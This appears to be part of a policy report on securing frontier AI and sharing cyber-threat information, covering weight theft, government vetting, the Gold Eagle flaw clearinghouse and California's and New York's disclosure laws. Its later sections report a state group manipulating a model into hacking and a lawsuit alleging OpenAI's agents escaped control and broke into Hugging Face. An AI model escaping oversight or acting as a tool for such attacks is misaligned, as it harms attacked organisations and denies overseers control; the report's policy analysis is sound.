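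A thief could also steal the know-how used to build models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes how techniques for building better models are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and how some can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A rival who learned these techniques would still have to train a model. But they can fit in a page of notes, which is too small to be caught by a limit on outgoing data designed to stop the theft of a terabyte of weights.

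### What the government could supply

Companies first need to know who is targeting them. Mitch and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies give higher priority to collecting intelligence on threats to AI companies. Executives could then decide how much to spend on security based on whether a state is targeting their models. One industry expert told the researchers that the government shares too many technical details that companies can get themselves, and too few assessments of such threats.

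The government could also help vet staff, and Mitch and colleagues describe several ways to do it.

- It could extend full security clearances to employees in sensitive jobs. Cleared staff would go through a background investigation and continuous checks afterwards, but only US citizens would qualify.
- It could investigate particular risks, such as links to a foreign intelligence service, and leave the hiring decision to the company. This could include foreigners but would need new legal authority.
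- It could check names against security databases and return a simple pass or fail. A similar programme for chemical plants found at least ten people with suspected terrorist links who had sought access.

Database checks are the quickest of these but would miss an employee with a clean record who later sells secrets for money. Thiergart and colleagues would add closer monitoring for people in more sensitive posts and require two people to be present in the most sensitive areas. They leave open whether even this would be enough without the government's help.

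Agencies also have long experience running secure buildings. The task force borrows from the rules for rooms that hold top-secret intelligence, which include shielding against spies who read the faint radio signals computers give off. Those rules were not written for data centres full of AI chips, and the task force thinks they may need updating. Rosen and Covino suggest that agencies and companies build a small pilot to find out whether a model can answer queries under very strong protection, and at what cost. The pilot would address the problem that the task force's isolated network leaves unsolved.

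Trial attacks are probably the most useful service the government could offer soon. Teams from the NSA, CISA and the armed forces can imitate foreign hackers, sometimes using classified knowledge of their methods. They can also be more patient than private testers, whose engagements typically last two to three months. CISA once spent eight months testing one civilian agency. The Cathedral case, where the agents found a way in through business software after attacks on Anthropic's own software had failed, shows why patience matters.

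These teams are short of people, however, including CISA's, which lost staff in early 2025. Companies may also hesitate to let officials into their networks, for fear of exposing trade secrets or inviting more regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with exercises in which the company's defenders watch the attack and work alongside the testers.

Research money would help most with hardware, which takes years to develop. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor for some of their protection, and commercial chip makers don't design against physical attacks. Mitch and colleagues want public funding for tests of confidential computing at the scale of the largest data centres. Beers proposes that the government's defence and intelligence research agencies fund secure ways of serving models and publish the designs so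 that every developer could use them.

### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues compared security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and the security field. They described four approaches and rated what each would achieve.

| Approach | How it would work | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
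|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new law would require developers of high-risk models to pass audits and government trial attacks, with fines or suspension for failures | High | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Developers would have to meet security standards to sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium would set standards, and outside auditors would check members | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
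| Voluntary cooperation | Agencies would offer intelligence, vetting, trial attacks and help with standards | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. The researchers see a drawback in every approach. Compulsory standards could slow innovation, favour large firms and encourage companies to do only what the standards require. Federal purchasing rules would not bind a developer that was willing to give up government customers. An industry consortium might keep its standards low to attract members.

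All the help described above is voluntary, and the researchers rate the voluntary approach lowest for security. Voluntary help protects only the companies that accept it. If several companies have models of similar ability, a hostile state can steal from the one with the weakest defences, so strong protection at another company does little to stop it from getting that ability. This is the best argument for compulsory standards at the frontier.

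### Subsidies, foreign staff and slower research

Free government help would subsidise some very rich companies, which can already hire good security teams. The usual reply is that the public would bear much of the harm from a theft, and that federal teams already test defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure for free. These reasons justify providing help, but not necessarily free of charge. The government could charge large developers for trial attacks and staff checks, and save its money for research that any company can use. Charging for a warning that a foreign state is attacking would make less sense, since the public wants the company to act on the warning.

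Vetting raises a more serious problem, because American AI companies depend heavily on foreign-born researchers. Requiring citizenship for sensitive jobs could drive some of them away, perhaps to the rivals the policy is meant to hold back. Companies can reduce the problem by giving fewer people access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, though others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Other staff could use the model through software that prevents them from copying it.

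That solution works much less well for know-how, which many researchers need to do their jobs. A company that vetted everyone who knew a valuable technique might have to vet most of its research staff. Targeted checks that are open to foreigners seem better than clearances here, provided people can challenge a mistaken result. Mitch and colleagues warn that government databases can wrongly flag people because their records are incomplete or outdated.

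Security can also slow research. Under the task force's design, training one model across several sites might become impossible, because the sites exchange more data than can be carried on drives. The task force therefore wants companies to prepare now so that they can switch to full level 5 protection within six months of deciding to. This would postpone much of the disruption, but companies would still have to pay early for buildings and hardware they might never need.

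The delay worth accepting to protect a model's weights depends partly on how soon others will match the model. Rosen and Covino estimate that China's AI industry is seven to eight months behind the American frontier. Defenders with early access to Mythos had only about four months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a model with similar hacking abilities. Once anyone can download a model with the same dangerous ability, guarding the older weights does little for public safety. Strong protection is therefore most valuable for a company's newest models, including those it has not yet released.

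## Sharing information about threats and software flaws

Even an AI company that guards its own systems well will usually see only part of an attack. CNAS (2026) recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Anthropic's model into hacking for a spying campaign. The model did 80 to 90% of the work while people supervised. Anthropic discovered the campaign through its own monitoring and could read the group's instructions to the model. Each target could see only what happened on its own network, and neither Anthropic nor the targets would have known if the group was also using a rival's model.

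Intelligence agencies may know who the attackers are but can't always say so without exposing their sources. Suppose the NSA reads some hackers' messages and learns the address of a server they plan to use. If it gives the address to 20 companies and they all block it within the hour, the hackers may realise that someone is reading their messages. The agency can leave out where the address came from, or wait until a company could have found it independently, but a vague or late warning is less useful. *Cybersecurity* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, mentions CISA's plans to make it easier to release the unclassified parts of warnings held in classified systems.

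### Where companies and agencies exchange warnings

CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 to plan with companies for major cyberattacks. One of its first jobs was responding to a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool hidden inside many commercial products. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that CISA and private companies needed months to find and fix the affected software. After rehearsing AI security incidents with AI companies, the Collaborative published a playbook in January 2025 on how companies could voluntarily report attacks on AI systems and flaws in them. There is no public count of what companies have reported since.

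CISA has also become a weaker partner. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that the Trump administration severely reduced the agency's capacity, ended an important mechanism for working with industry and froze many partnerships with infrastructure operators.

AI companies share information with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. Rivals have a reason to share because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's. But the Forum publishes little about what its members exchange, so outsiders can't tell whether a warning has ever stopped an attack. Developers outside the Forum also have no right to the warnings.

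The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a third channel, an information-sharing and analysis centre for AI led by Homeland Security. Banks and power companies have long had centres of this kind, where members pool warnings about attacks. The AI centre does not appear to have opened. The White House did not mention it when launching its clearinghouse for software flaws in July 2026, and neither does *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley that describes new federal, state and private schemes. The alert is about flaws rather than threats in general, so the omission doesn't prove that the centre never opened.

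AI also may not need its own centre. Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cyber coordinator, now leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. He told CyberScoop it may turn out that "phishing is still phishing" even when AI tools do it. In that case, the existing channels would be enough. A new channel would make more sense for problems only AI developers have, such as rivals using a model's answers to copy it.

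### The 2015 information-sharing law

Companies share information more readily when their lawyers think it is safe, so Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law protects companies that give the government or each other "cyber threat indicators", which are technical details of an attack or a weakness, or "defensive measures", such as a patch.

A bank that finds an unrepaired flaw in its payment software takes legal risks if it shares that information. If it tells the government, a regulator might use the report against it, or someone might obtain the report under the Freedom of Information Act. If the bank also warns its competitors, it could face a claim of collusion, and if it passes on its lawyers' analysis, it might lose the right to keep that analysis confidential in court. The 2015 law protects against each of these risks. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity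 Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists the exemption from public-records requests, the limits on liability and the safeguard for legal privilege, and Wiley adds protection from antitrust law and regulatory enforcement.

These protections cover the act of sharing, but they don't excuse the bank for leaving the flaw open, and customers could still sue over a later break-in. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports that in July 2026, even though the law was in force, a cybersecurity lawyer warned that reporting flaws to the new federal clearinghouse could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits.

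The law also fits AI imperfectly. Daniel thinks its definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he wants Congress to add terms for activities such as distillation. The gap is larger for weapons, because the law is about threats to computer systems. A company that warned its rivals about a customer seeking help with a pathogen would probably have to rely on other legal protection.

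The law had a ten-year life, and since it ran out Congress has renewed it only for short periods.

| Date | What happened to the law |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Expired, as a government shutdown began |
| 12 November 2025 | Revived until 30 January 2026 |
| End of January 2026 | Lapsed again for several days |
| February 2026 | Extended to 30 September 2026 |
| Late September 2026 | Extended to 11 December 2026 |

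The first four entries come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) and Inside Privacy, and the last from Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). In early December 2026, CISA 2015 was therefore still in force but due to expire within days.

Few people in Congress oppose the law itself. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate's Homeland Security committee, will accept a long renewal only with an amendment that stops the government from pressing social media companies to remove speech. He is angry that the agency CISA tried to influence what platforms took down during the Biden administration. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the agency with the law.

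In November, 35 industry groups asked Congress to act (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). They wanted the information sharing law renewed for ten years as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

### How Gold Eagle handles a flaw

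Gold Eagle is the federal clearinghouse for software flaws that people find with AI. Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to create it, and the White House (2026) announced it on 14 July, 12 days late. The Treasury leads it, with CISA and the Defense Department. Taking part is voluntary.

Officials did not say which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). They named none of the companies involved, although Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch that Anthropic had said it would join.

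If a company's AI finds a flaw in a free software library that thousands of products use, the company can report it to Gold Eagle, which takes in AI-generated reports in bulk. People who find flaws in the ordinary way continue to use VINCE, an online platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, where analysts and software makers discuss each case. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the security firm Chainguard, says most finders will probably keep going straight to whoever maintains the software. He expects them to turn to the clearinghouse when a flaw needs national coordination.

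If ten companies scan the same library with similar models, its maintainer may get ten reports of one flaw. Gold Eagle screens out duplicate reports before opening a case in VINCE, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). It is also supposed to stop participants from scanning the same software. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for handling software flaws, points out that this works only for participants, so everyone else will keep scanning whatever software they choose.

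Someone then has to confirm that the flaw is real. Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), a presentation from before the launch, describes how this works in VINCE. An analyst checks the report against known flaws and old cases, puts the finder in touch with the software's maker, and asks the maker to verify the claim. A laboratory can assess the technical impact if necessary.

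Experts disagree about how hard it still is to validate reported flaws. Lorenc calls the worry about validation a bit outdated, because users of Mythos and similar models have become much better at separating real flaws from nonsense. Moussouris writes that validation is still largely human work. She told Cybersecurity Dive that the Carnegie Mellon team can't afford enough analysts, and that reports could wait weeks or months without more funding. Both may be right, because a maintainer may still not trust a report without reading it, even if a model has made it more reliable.

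The government can help most by ranking flaws by urgency. It knows more than a software maker about which systems foreign spies want to sabotage and which industries criminals are attacking. An ordinary-looking flaw in a water utility's control software might deserve attention before a more spectacular one in a video game. But Moussouris objects that one central list can't be right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency, because they use the same software for different things. The clearinghouse could avoid some of this problem by identifying the flaws attackers are likely to use and letting each organisation decide what to repair first.

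A White House official promised a team of government and industry engineers to help repair flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Gold Eagle cannot order companies to fix flaws. Its help could matter most to the volunteers who maintain free software, many of whom say AI-generated reports have overwhelmed them. Gold Eagle could also share fixes that users have written for old versions the maintainers no longer support.

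Finally, somebody has to warn the owners of affected systems and tell them what to install, or how to reduce the risk if they can't install anything. A rural water company, for example, may not know that its equipment contains the flawed library. When Gold Eagle began taking reports, its administrators were still building a way to send them out without leaks.

### Repairs are falling behind

Most of these steps come after discovery, and discovery has sped up far more than repair. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which would be about 1,400 of this year's flaws. Defenders could manage the surge if they knew in advance which flaws those were, but they mostly don't, so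 even a moderately accurate ranking would save a lot of work.

Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with its AI gives some idea of the backlog. Moussouris wrote in July that software makers had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid flaws reported to them, or about 6%. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck later counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. The repaired share fell to about 4% in roughly four months because the number of flaws awaiting repair more than tripled, while the number of repairs little more than doubled.

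The true number of repairs is probably higher than the ledger shows. Moussouris complained that Anthropic was not keeping it up to date, and a maintainer may fix a flaw without telling the company. Maintainers had also had little time to act on many of the newer reports. But even with three times as many repairs as recorded, nearly nine in ten of the flaws would still have been open.

Large software companies do better than volunteers. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that in October alone Microsoft fixed more flaws than in any previous full year. Microsoft has staff and money that a volunteer lacks, and can use AI to write patches as well as to find flaws. But its customers still have to install every patch. Hackers can now use AI to write an attack within minutes of learning about a flaw, and the security firm Mandiant found in March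 that patches appeared on average seven days after the attacks did.

Gold Eagle therefore seems unlikely to help much by finding more flaws, which is one of the tasks in the order. The White House said that models such as Mythos would be used in the search. Unless there are also more engineers to fix flaws, finding more of them will mainly add to the repair backlog. A July commentary in CyberScoop warned that the clearinghouse could collect information and hold meetings but stall at the hard part.

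### The PHP emergency

The last step, telling people, caused trouble in October. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. They found two critical flaws that could expose data and let hackers take control of a system. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that fixes came out on 21 October. US agencies urged website owners to install them the same day (DiMolfetta, *US agencies urge fixes for programming language flaws*, 2026).

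But word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before fixes were in place. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had reported millions of attempts to exploit the flaws (DiMolfetta, *PHP flaws draw millions of hacking attempts amid global push for fixes*, 2026).

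SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. Rapid patching and the temporary restrictions may partly explain this, though it's hard to know how bad a week without them would have been.

The maintainers repaired the flaw without a long wait, so the main difficulty was deciding whom to tell before the fix was released, rather than finding engineers. A hospital that hears two days early can prepare to install a fix overnight, but each additional organisation told early could leak the news. Gold Eagle would face this choice with every serious flaw. For software as widespread as PHP, telling a few large hosting companies first would protect many sites while few people knew about the flaw,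 whereas telling every infrastructure operator would come close to publishing it.

Gold Eagle also creates a new target for thieves. Moussouris calls a central store of unrepaired flaws a "bug jackpot", because a thief could get from one database what would otherwise require breaking into a thousand organisations. She also recalls that CISA left keys to its Amazon cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months. Before reporting a dangerous flaw, a company may reasonably want to know how the government will store the information, which officials did not explain at the launch.

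### What makes companies contribute or stop

An older scheme suggests that legal protection is not enough to keep people sharing. After Congress passed the 2015 law, Homeland Security ran a free service that automatically sent technical warnings between organisations' computers. GAO reports that agencies met the law's requirements, and judges that the measures taken under it "positively contributed" to sharing. CISA also worked with 15 private threat-intelligence companies to make the service easier to use.

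Yet Homeland Security's inspector general found in September 2024 that the number of warnings passing through the service had fallen by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022. One federal agency that had contributed heavily stopped because of security concerns about moving its data into the system, and CISA had no strategy for recruiting or keeping contributors. The law was in force throughout, so a service could meet every legal requirement and still become much less useful because one big contributor left.

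The law's lapses also test whether companies will share information without its protections. Industry groups had warned that sharing would fall if the protections ended, and a White House official said at Gold Eagle's launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without them. But companies kept sharing during the lapse of autumn 2025, although they had to reassess their legal risks, according to Data Protection Report's *CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025). Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share.

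This is only weak evidence that companies could do without the law. The first lapse lasted six weeks, and companies had reason to expect that Congress would revive the protections, perhaps retroactively, because Peters had introduced a bill to do so. Daniel also leads a group of companies that had already decided to share, so he is less likely to notice those whose lawyers told them not to start. Gold Eagle depends on companies like these starting to share. Even a bank that has exchanged lists of malicious addresses for years may refuse to tell the Treasury about an unfixed flaw in its own systems.

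Contracts could cover some of the risk if the law lapses again. Wiley suggests that the terms for joining Gold Eagle, or a policy adopted by the administration, might protect companies. A contract can keep the government from publishing a report, but it can't stop an outsider from suing. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief now at Keeper Security, told GovCIO Media & Research (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*) that he would amend the law to protect companies that report their own problems in good faith from the legal consequences. That would bring in more reports, but Congress would have to write the protection narrowly so that a careless company couldn't escape a lawsuit over a flaw just by reporting it.

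Trust in the people running a scheme also matters. The Treasury has some claim to lead, since large banks were among the first to use Mythos. But Moussouris says that researchers and software makers have spent decades building trust with the Carnegie Mellon team and have working relationships with CISA, while the Treasury has neither. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the firm Corridor, would restore CISA's staff and partnerships rather than create a new clearinghouse. He sees "no need for the government to step in here" because private companies are already doing the work.

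Several hubs for sharing information about software flaws had started by the summer. The Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates the disclosure of flaws in free software, with support from Anthropic and Microsoft. Chainguard's Athena does related work with partners including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, and IBM and Red Hat sell repairs through Lightwell. A company with a flaw to report now has several places to send it, and if each hub receives different reports, the information will again be scattered.

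Stamos's objection is convincing for scanning and removing duplicates, which the private hubs can do at least as well. It is less convincing for ranking and warning infrastructure operators, where the government has intelligence the hubs lack. Even Lorenc, who runs a competing scheme, says that telling people about a flaw and what to do about it is "a really important role for the government". Gold Eagle might therefore attract more contributions if it did less and sent useful warnings back to the companies that report to it. Moussouris wants officials to record repair rates and times now, so they can later measure whether the clearinghouse has improved them.

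## Laws that require companies to disclose how they manage risk

AI companies gain much less from telling the public how well they control the dangers of their own models than from warning others about an attacker, which may bring them a useful warning in return. California and New York have therefore passed laws that require companies to disclose this. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's will take effect on 1 January 2027.

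Disclosure lets outsiders compare a company's promises with its conduct. Suppose a company says it will test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, but its report on the latest model mentions no such test. Anyone who reads both documents can see the gap. A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks only its reputation, but a law can make the promise binding, so that the company also risks a fine.

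In her CSET post, Beers calls for AI companies to disclose how they intend their models to behave, what the models can do, how the companies manage risk, and who has access. A company can be open about one of these while hiding another. Documents on intended behaviour show whether a troubling answer was a mistake or a choice, and capability results show how much harm a model could do if someone misused it. Beers thinks the public should know who has access because abilities such as hacking and military strategy could help individuals consolidate power. If a company kept its best hacking model for its own executives, its documents on the other three subjects might not reveal it.

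### What SB 53 requires

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. After vetoing a broader bill, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts, and legislators used their advice to write SB 53. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes its approach as "very light-touch". In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper still expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States.

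AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used for later fine-tuning. That many calculations would take nearly four months on 10,000 chips that each performed a thousand trillion a second. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Most of the disclosure duties, and all of the fines, apply only to large developers.

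The law covers "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's framework sets its threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so a plan built around that figure could leave out an accident that killed 100 people.

The definition covers three routes to harm. A model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could escape the control of its developer or user. Or it could carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs the model therefore seems to fall outside the law, even though the federal review of new models focuses on hacking.

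Each large developer must write a framework for managing these risks, publish it and follow it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside testers, the security of unreleased weights, and the dangers of using its models inside the company. But the law does not set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be. A company that never used outside testers could apparently comply by saying so. Each developer must review its framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

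The company must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Even smaller frontier developers must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their tests for catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took to follow their frameworks. The "system cards" that companies already publish with their models can serve as the report. The law leaves each company to explain in its framework when a modification is big enough to require a new report.

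A company must publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to outsiders. For internal use, it must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests, so the public learns least about internal models, which may be more capable than any on sale.

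Companies may also black out parts of their public documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the original for five years. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If CAISI's testing agreements count as contracts and require secrecy, this exception could limit what a company must publish about government tests.

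A large developer that fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about its compliance or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that can be fined, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The law has no rule for counting violations, so the total penalty for a long-running breach is hard to predict.

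Of the topics on Beers's list, SB 53 requires companies to disclose the most about risk management. It also requires a summary of dangerous capabilities. It requires much less about intended behaviour, since a company must state what the model is for but need not publish the document that defines how the model should act. On access, the company must disclose its general restrictions but not which organisations have its most powerful model.

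### New York's version

New York's legislature passed a more demanding bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 aligned it with California's law. The technology industry had also pressed for changes, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

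The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies the definitions and most of the duties in California's law word for word. The main differences in disclosure and enforcement follow.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | Describes how the company "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how the company "handles" the same ten topics |
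| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts |
| Registration | None | A statement of owners and contacts, renewed at least every two years |
| Who pays for supervision | No charge to developers | Large developers share the cost |
| New disclosure duties | Need a new law | The regulator can add them |
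| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

New York's regulator will be a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The office's power to write rules could matter more than the larger fines. If companies fill their frameworks with vague promises, the office can require more information without waiting for the legislature, and it can cite the words "in detail" as a reason to do so. New York also has shorter deadlines for reporting accidents.

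### Evidence on what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by university researchers, measures how much AI companies publish about their main models. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering topics such as training data, risk tests and the effects of a model after its release. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, and gathered the information themselves for six of the 13. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

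The average had been 58 the year before, but that comparison exaggerates the decline. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, whose low scores pulled the average down. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Google's by six and Anthropic's by five, and the new indicators may explain part of that too. But some of the decline was real. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

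Many of the indicators have little to do with severe risks, so a high total doesn't mean a company is safe. The findings on testing are more relevant. Companies tended to publish their test results but not enough about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers could not tell how much of a good score came from memorised answers. SB 53 requires only summaries of tests and results, so a company could comply without fixing either problem.

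In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%.

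The median is low partly because the scores compare AI companies with aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgement, and they measure whether a commitment appears in the document, not whether the company keeps it. The 54% figure is harder to dismiss because it counts only commitments that at least one competitor had already made.

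Vague wording is the biggest obstacle to enforcement. Many of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. If a company promises to pause "as appropriate" and then continues, nobody can show that it broke its promise. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to the companies themselves than to outsiders trying to hold them to account. They also note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53.

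Both studies appeared in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so they provide a baseline for judging the law but can't show whether it has improved anything. Scoring the same companies again on the same criteria would be a fairly easy way to find out.

### A disputed model report

OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, led to the first prominent accusation that a company had broken SB 53. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not followed its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute, which shows how much of such a report a reader can check.

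OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Readers can't repeat all the tests behind the rating, but they have little reason to doubt it, because exaggerating the danger would only bring the company extra duties. They can also look up those duties in OpenAI's published framework. According to the Midas Project, the duties included safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

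OpenAI had already written in the report released with the model that a model needs these safeguards only if it combines high hacking ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. Anyone can check that claim against the framework too. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did so and found the original wording unambiguous. OpenAI thinks the wording is ambiguous and says it was trying to clarify it.

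Readers mostly have to take on trust the next claim, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI based it on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. Readers can see the experts' conclusion but can't question them or weigh any disagreement among them.

OpenAI has no direct test of autonomy because, it says, it has no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project argues that the company therefore couldn't rule out autonomy, especially as an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already scored higher than any other model on tests of working alone. OpenAI could make its judgements about autonomy easier to check by announcing in advance which scores on its indirect tests would count as long-range autonomy.

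If OpenAI misread its framework, it may have violated SB 53 even if the mistake was honest. The law excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and no public finding appears to have followed.

The accusation is credible enough to deserve a response from the state. The law and the published framework allowed outsiders to name the promise they thought OpenAI had broken, rather than just argue about whether it was careful enough. But outsiders can't sue the company, so the complaint goes no further unless the attorney general takes it up.

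### California's case against OpenAI

In mid-November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a different matter. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026), he accused the company of making deceptive safety claims and putting the public at risk. The case arose from the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

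The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but that it missed signs its agents had escaped, learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later, and broke its own internal policies. The state also says OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

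Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 would let him seek only a fine if OpenAI failed to follow its framework, while in this case he is also asking the court to order the company to change its conduct. Another is that the older laws cover misleading statements unrelated to catastrophic risk. SB 53 could still be relevant to the case, because the unfair competition law covers business practices that break other statutes.

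The state's difficulty in getting information is more worrying for SB 53. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that Bonta's office had served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, in late September. The complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The company already had to send another state office regular summaries of its assessments of internal risk, but the state's lawyers evidently could not learn what they needed from those summaries. Because the company designs the assessments and writes the summaries itself, a summary could easily leave out a problem that its staff had not noticed.

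### Weaker promises and more paperwork

Disclosure laws could lead companies to promise less. If one developer promises to hold back any dangerous model until outsiders have approved its safeguards, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures", only the first has made a promise that a court could easily judge broken, though both have published a framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, says the law amounts to telling companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

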